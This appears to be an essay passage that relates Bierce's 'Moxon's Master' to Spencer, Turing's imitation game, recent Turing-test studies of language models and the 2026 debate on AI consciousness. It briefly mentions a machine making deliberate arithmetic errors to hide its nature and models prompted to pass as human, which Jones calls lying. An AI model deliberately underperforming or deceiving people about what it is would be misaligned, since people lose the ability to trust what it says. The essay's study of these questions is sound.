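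The new chapter lists activities that plainly show life but don't fit the definition. A frog's heart keeps beating after it is cut out. A cancer grows without responding to anything in its host's surroundings. Neither a laugh nor a workman's whistling adjusts anything to anything else. Spencer's clearest example compares a hawk, which turns when the pigeon it is chasing turns, with a boy in an epileptic fit. The boy's movements correspond to nothing around him, yet they show life just as much as the hawk's do.

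Spencer concludes that his definition described the form of life but left out its substance. If life is a combination of changes, he asks, "Changes of what?" He compares his formula to a cheque with no amount written on it. The missing element is some principle of activity, which he cannot identify. He rejects the idea of a separate vital force, partly because he cannot imagine where it would go while a dried-up rotifer, a microscopic water animal, lies like a speck of dust for years before water revives it. He also cannot imagine how the chemistry of living matter could produce this kind of activity. He decides that life in its essence is unknowable, but keeps the old definition for ordinary purposes because it still describes how living things normally behave.

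These admissions do not refute Moxon directly. Almost all of Spencer's new examples show that the definition is too narrow because it leaves out living things, whereas Moxon's argument would be weakened if the definition covered things that are not alive. But Moxon had called it the only possible definition of life, and Spencer now said that it missed the essential thing. A machine might therefore fit the definition exactly and still lack what is essential to life.

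Moxon could reply that if nobody can say what the principle of activity is, nobody can show that a machine lacks it, though he couldn't show that a machine has it either. For example, the automaton shakes before it attacks, and the friend compares it to a man with palsy. Like the boy's fit, the shaking corresponds to nothing external. Spencer counts the boy's convulsions as signs of life because he already knows that boys are alive, but he has no such knowledge about the automaton.

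### "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm"

Moxon's last argument is a single sentence. He asks whether his friend happens to know that "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm". The friend says "O bother them both!" and leaves.

The claim about rhythm probably comes from another book by Spencer, *First Principles* (1862), which has a chapter called "The Rhythm of Motion". Moxon doesn't name the book, but he has just been quoting Spencer, and the friend soon reasons from the premise that "all motion is rhythmic", the chapter's thesis. The idea was uncommon, and Spencer says in a footnote that for some years he thought he was the only one who held it, until he found that the physicist John Tyndall did too.

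Spencer uses "rhythm" to mean any movement back and forth or up and down. He finds it in flapping sails, winding rivers, tides, the orbits of planets and the price of wheat. He explains it by what he calls the persistence of force, roughly the principle that energy is never lost. When someone pulls back a prong of a tuning-fork and lets go, the tension in the metal drives the prong back to its resting place. Its momentum then carries it past that point until tension builds up on the other side. Spencer argues that something similar must happen wherever opposing forces are out of balance, which he takes to be everywhere.

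Spencer counts consciousness as one more example of rhythm. A person who seems to feel a steady pressure on his arm is, Spencer says, having the feeling repeatedly, with quick thoughts in between about where it is and what is causing it. If the mind could stay fixed in one state, thinking would stop. Grief comes in bursts, and people have moods that return after weeks or months. Moxon goes further than Spencer when he calls consciousness the "creature" of rhythm, by which he means that rhythm produces it. Earlier in the same book, Spencer says that mental action depends on a nervous apparatus and that how motion becomes feeling is a mystery nobody can solve, and Moxon's sentence leaves out both points.

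Out in the rain, the friend takes Moxon's claim further. He reasons that if consciousness is the product of rhythm, then all things are conscious, because all things have motion and all motion is rhythmic. His last two premises, if true, show that everything has rhythm. But his conclusion also requires that rhythm produce consciousness wherever it occurs, and Moxon hasn't said that. Bread is a product of flour, but a house with flour in it may have no bread. Consciousness might likewise need much else besides rhythm, such as a brain, or a particular kind of rhythm that looms do not have.

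The argument becomes valid if Moxon's sentence means that all rhythm produces consciousness. But then the sentence contains nearly the whole conclusion, and neither man gives any evidence for it. They would also have to say that the price of wheat is conscious, if a price counts as a thing. Spencer's thesis is also doubtful, since a body thrown fast enough to escape the Earth's pull does not swing back. Even if all motion were rhythmic, a feature that everything shares could not explain why men are conscious and stones apparently are not.

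During the friend's conversion, a great light seems to shine on him, as it did on Saul of Tarsus, and invisible wings seem to carry him through the air. He quotes the phrase "the endless variety and excitement of philosophic thought", which Library of America traces to the 1867 edition of Lewes's history of philosophy. In *The Principles of Biology*, Spencer includes Lewes's definition of life among those he considered inadequate.

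The friend gets no new evidence on his walk, but Moxon's sentence comes back to him "over and over" and seems deeper each time. Canty noticed that repetition works on him much as it would on a machine. The friend even wonders whether Moxon reached the idea by the "tortuous and uncertain road of observation", as though that were a lesser way to reach it.

The conversion lasts only until he sees the chess game. He suspects a trick and thinks bitterly of his "intellectual transports". The reaction is odd, because he has just decided that everything is conscious. The automaton moves, so by his own reasoning it has rhythm and therefore a mind. Yet he is about to leave in disgust, and he stays only because he sees it shrug.

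## From Turing's 1950 paper to the debate in 2026

Half a century after Bierce's story appeared, the English mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, took up the friend's opening question in the philosophical journal *Mind*. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) begins as Moxon does, by saying that anyone who asks whether machines can think should first define "machine" and "think". He then declines to define them. If the meanings depend on how people commonly use the words, he writes, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. The same objection applies to Moxon's popular dictionary, because it records how people use a word. Moxon used it to show that a man is a thinking machine without learning anything about machines such as looms.

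### A game in place of a definition

Turing replaces the question of whether machines can think with what he calls the imitation game. In its first form, an interrogator questions an unseen man and woman through typewritten messages and has to say which is which. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead, for instance by claiming that his hair is shingled and about nine inches long. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

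In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet and finds a checkmate in fifteen seconds. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for half a minute and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he later writes that a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. Poe had taken the Turk's defeats as proof that a man was inside, but that inference fails if a machine can lose on purpose.

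Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing's first version of the game, in 1948, was about chess. A weak player had to work out from the moves alone whether his opponent was another weak player or someone mechanically following a written chess program. The friend in Moxon's doorway faces much the same puzzle, except that he can see the figure and barely understands the game. If the critics who think Haley or a mistress is hidden inside the figure are right, Bierce's set-up reverses Turing's, with a person passing for a machine. Turing thought a man would do this very badly, because his slow arithmetic would give him away. Chess was safer for an impostor in 1899, since nobody had seen a machine play a whole game and could say what that should look like.

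Turing wants to exclude "men born in the usual manner", much as the friend protests that by "machine" he does not mean a man. Turing finds it hard to write a definition that does this, because someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. So he allows only digital computers. But he drops the other half of the friend's definition, that man controls the machine. He wants to include machines whose builders cannot explain how they work, and he expects a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it. Moxon goes further when he mutters about machines that control their makers.

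Admitting only digital computers excludes less than it seems to. A digital computer moves step by step from one distinct state to another according to a table of instructions, and Turing explains that one such computer, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program, can imitate any other machine that works in distinct steps. Its material makes no difference in principle. Babbage planned his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer he never finished, entirely in wheels and cards, so Turing dismisses as superstition the idea that computers resemble brains because both use electricity. Turing looks for likeness in how a thing functions, so he does not have to say that minerals think, as Moxon felt obliged to when his friend asked. Moxon came close to the idea of comparing functions when he talked about the complexity of machines, but he did not develop it.

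Turing admits that the game has a limit. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and it would lose. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine wins. A loom that thought only about weaving would lose, but that would not show that Moxon was wrong.

### Brains and bad temper

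The friend had asked what a machine could think with if it had no brain. By 1950 the objection had become more precise. Nerve impulses vary smoothly in size, and a tiny difference in one may have large effects, so a computer that jumps between separate states might be unable to imitate a nervous system. Turing calls this the argument from continuity in the nervous system, which is unrelated to Moxon's continuity argument. He replies that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. For example, if the other player were a differential analyser, which calculates with smoothly varying quantities, and the interrogator asked it for the value of pi, a digital computer could not predict its exact answer. But the computer could pick at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 most often, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

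Moxon answered the objection that thinking requires a brain by pointing to a vine, which has no brain but which he believed could think. Turing's reply is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether vines think, but it will satisfy only those who accept the imitation game as a test of thinking. If thinking requires something in the nerves that never affects a typed answer, the interrogator will miss it.

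Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, where Turing also worked, had made a similar complaint in a 1949 lecture. As Turing quotes him, Jefferson would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. No mechanism, he said, could feel grief when its valves fused, or "be angry or depressed when it cannot get what it wants".

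Bierce's automaton appears to feel anger at losing. It shrugs and strikes the table when the game is nearly lost, and after the checkmate it goes for Moxon's throat. Jefferson would not have been convinced. He asked for feeling and ruled out a machine that would "merely artificially signal" it, which he considered easy to arrange. An inventor could build a machine that shrugs, and the attack may have been a breakdown.

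Turing answers that, by Jefferson's standard taken strictly, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the only way to be certain that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the position that a person can be sure of no mind but his own. Most people avoid it, Turing says, by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagines an examiner questioning the sonnet-writing machine about its first line, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, the examiner suggests, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, and the machine replies that by a winter's day one means a typical one. Turing doubts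 that Jefferson would call a long run of such answers an easy contrivance.

Moxon's automaton never speaks, so it could not take Turing's test. The examiner in that test can base each question on the last answer, which makes a prepared performance much harder to sustain. In this respect, the test would provide far better evidence of thinking than anything in Moxon's house.

Still, Jefferson had more choices than Turing offered him. People credit one another with minds partly because they have the same sort of body and came into the world in the same way. Someone who accepts this can reject solipsism and still want stronger evidence from a machine than from a neighbour. The friend's question about the brain was a crude version of this position. Turing grants that consciousness is mysterious but says that nobody needs to solve the mystery before answering his question. That is true of the question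 about the game, but much less clearly true of the one he started with, which he calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace also bears on Moxon's idea that a machine absorbs its maker's intelligence. Lovelace, who wrote an early account of Babbage's Analytical Engine, had said that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing proposes building a simple program, something like a child's mind, and educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. The machine would then get much of its ability from human beings, as Moxon supposed, but by a process that an engineer could build and check. Turing adds that none of this assumes the machine feels anything.

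The main difference between Moxon and Turing is that Moxon argues from the nature of matter, while Turing argues from what a machine can do in conversation. Moxon does use the behaviour of plants as evidence, but he reasons from plants to atoms, and then from the nature of atoms to machines. He never offers anything a machine has done as proof, even though there is apparently a remarkable one in the next room.

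Turing admits that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view. He calls two of his analogies "recitations tending to produce belief", a phrase that would also fit Moxon's sentence about rhythm and its effect on a man walking in the rain. He says the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

### Bierce, Butler and the claim to be first

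The first entry in Turing's bibliography is Butler's *Erewhon*, specifically the three chapters of "The Book of the Machines", though he dates the novel to 1865, seven years too early. He does not discuss Butler in the paper, and he names neither Bierce nor Spencer. No link from Bierce to Turing is known. If Bierce had read Butler, that common source could explain some of the resemblance even if Turing never saw the story. Bierce and Turing also shared a taste for comedy. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

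The critic S. T. Joshi makes a different claim for Bierce. Library of America quotes him as saying that the story must be "one of the earliest tales genuinely to deal with" artificial intelligence. The publisher exaggerates this in *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)*, claiming that Joshi and many other scholars consider it "the story that started it all".

Joshi's claim is defensible in his own wording but not in the inflated version. Butler had argued about conscious machines at length in 1872. In 1879, twenty years before Bierce's story, the New York *Sun* printed Edward Page Mitchell's tale of an artificial mind, "The Ablest Man in the World", in which a surgeon gives a simpleton a clockwork brain and turns him into a formidable statesman. *War with the Robots*, an anthology that Library of America also quotes, locates Bierce's originality in his grasp of the "radical philosophical implications"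 of an intelligent machine, but Butler had seen most of those implications too.

The website HiLobrow introduces *The Mind Machine (4)*, by Williams (1919), as part of what is generally considered the first work about a dystopia brought on by a rogue artificial intelligence. This doesn't compete with Joshi's claim, because Bierce's story has one machine and one death but no dystopia. SF Encyclopedia's *Bierce, Ambrose* calls the story an "early Robot tale", which is accurate if the figure sitting on the box is a robot. Joshi's claim holds even if it isn't, because the friends still argue over whether machines think.

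Bierce seems to have been unusually early in putting a long argument about machine thought beside an ambiguous piece of behaviour and letting a witness try to connect them. Butler's treatise has no such scene, and Turing later turned a similar one into an experiment.

### Language models play the game

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Two years later, according to Temtsin and colleagues, he said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, eventually did well on the test.

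Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to decide which was human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. Some models were given only background information, such as recent news, and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experimenters included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They analysed 1,023 games, then ran another 396 that lasted fifteen minutes.

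| Machine | Time limit | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
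| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators therefore took GPT-4.5 for the human nearly three times as often as they chose the actual human. Turing's prediction came true by a wide margin, about 25 years late. But the 70 per cent mark was never very demanding. ELIZA does little more than match patterns and turn statements into questions, yet interrogators identified it correctly in only 77 per cent of the short games. Some took ELIZA for the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

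The interrogators also asked different questions from the ones Turing imagined. Jones and Bergen found that they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something tended to be right. Turing had worried that skill at arithmetic would expose the machine, and now almost any sort of knowledge can expose it.

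Temtsin and colleagues object that five minutes is too short and that Turing's standard was the result of the game between a man and a woman, not a 50 per cent chance rate. They ran both games with no time limit, 37 times each. Interrogators correctly identified the man posing as a woman in 16 games and the computer in 36, so the computer failed badly by Turing's own comparison. However, the computer was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, and it was told to answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences. The length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy. The result counts against that model with that prompt, but gives little reason to think more time would have exposed newer models.

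In Finland, a newer model did pass without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs sharply from the written language. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt and told it roughly how long each answer should be, so that length would not give it away. In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided 3. With so few games, the judges may still have had a modest ability to spot the machine, and they asked only about five questions each. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human, and they were right in only two.

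Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, and Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that it tests humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Moxon never claimed that his machines could pass as human. Doing so is partly a matter of deception, and Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

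### Ability and consciousness in 2026

Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The dispute now is mostly over whether machines are conscious, a question Moxon did not separate from whether they think. Machines' ability is no longer much in doubt. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI.

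None of this settles whether the models feel anything. In October, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Elgan (2026) ridicules the ban in *Is AI conscious?* but quotes the company as limiting it to extreme cases. Business Standard reported in "Can AI 'feel' pain?" (October 2026) that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake.

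Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, rejects even uncertainty about AI consciousness, writing in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that "AIs are not conscious". In the same piece, he credits a group of AI agents with "world class hacking capabilities". He thinks consciousness very likely needs a living body with a drive to keep itself going. This condition resembles the link Spencer made between correspondence and survival.

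Suleyman's stronger argument is that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about itself are no evidence of an inner life, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as "deeply uncertain". This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to detect feeling by Turing's method of questioning. If a model were trained to deny having feelings, its denials would be no evidence either. Suleyman also concedes that the science of consciousness "is not settled", which supports his "very likely" better than his flat denial.
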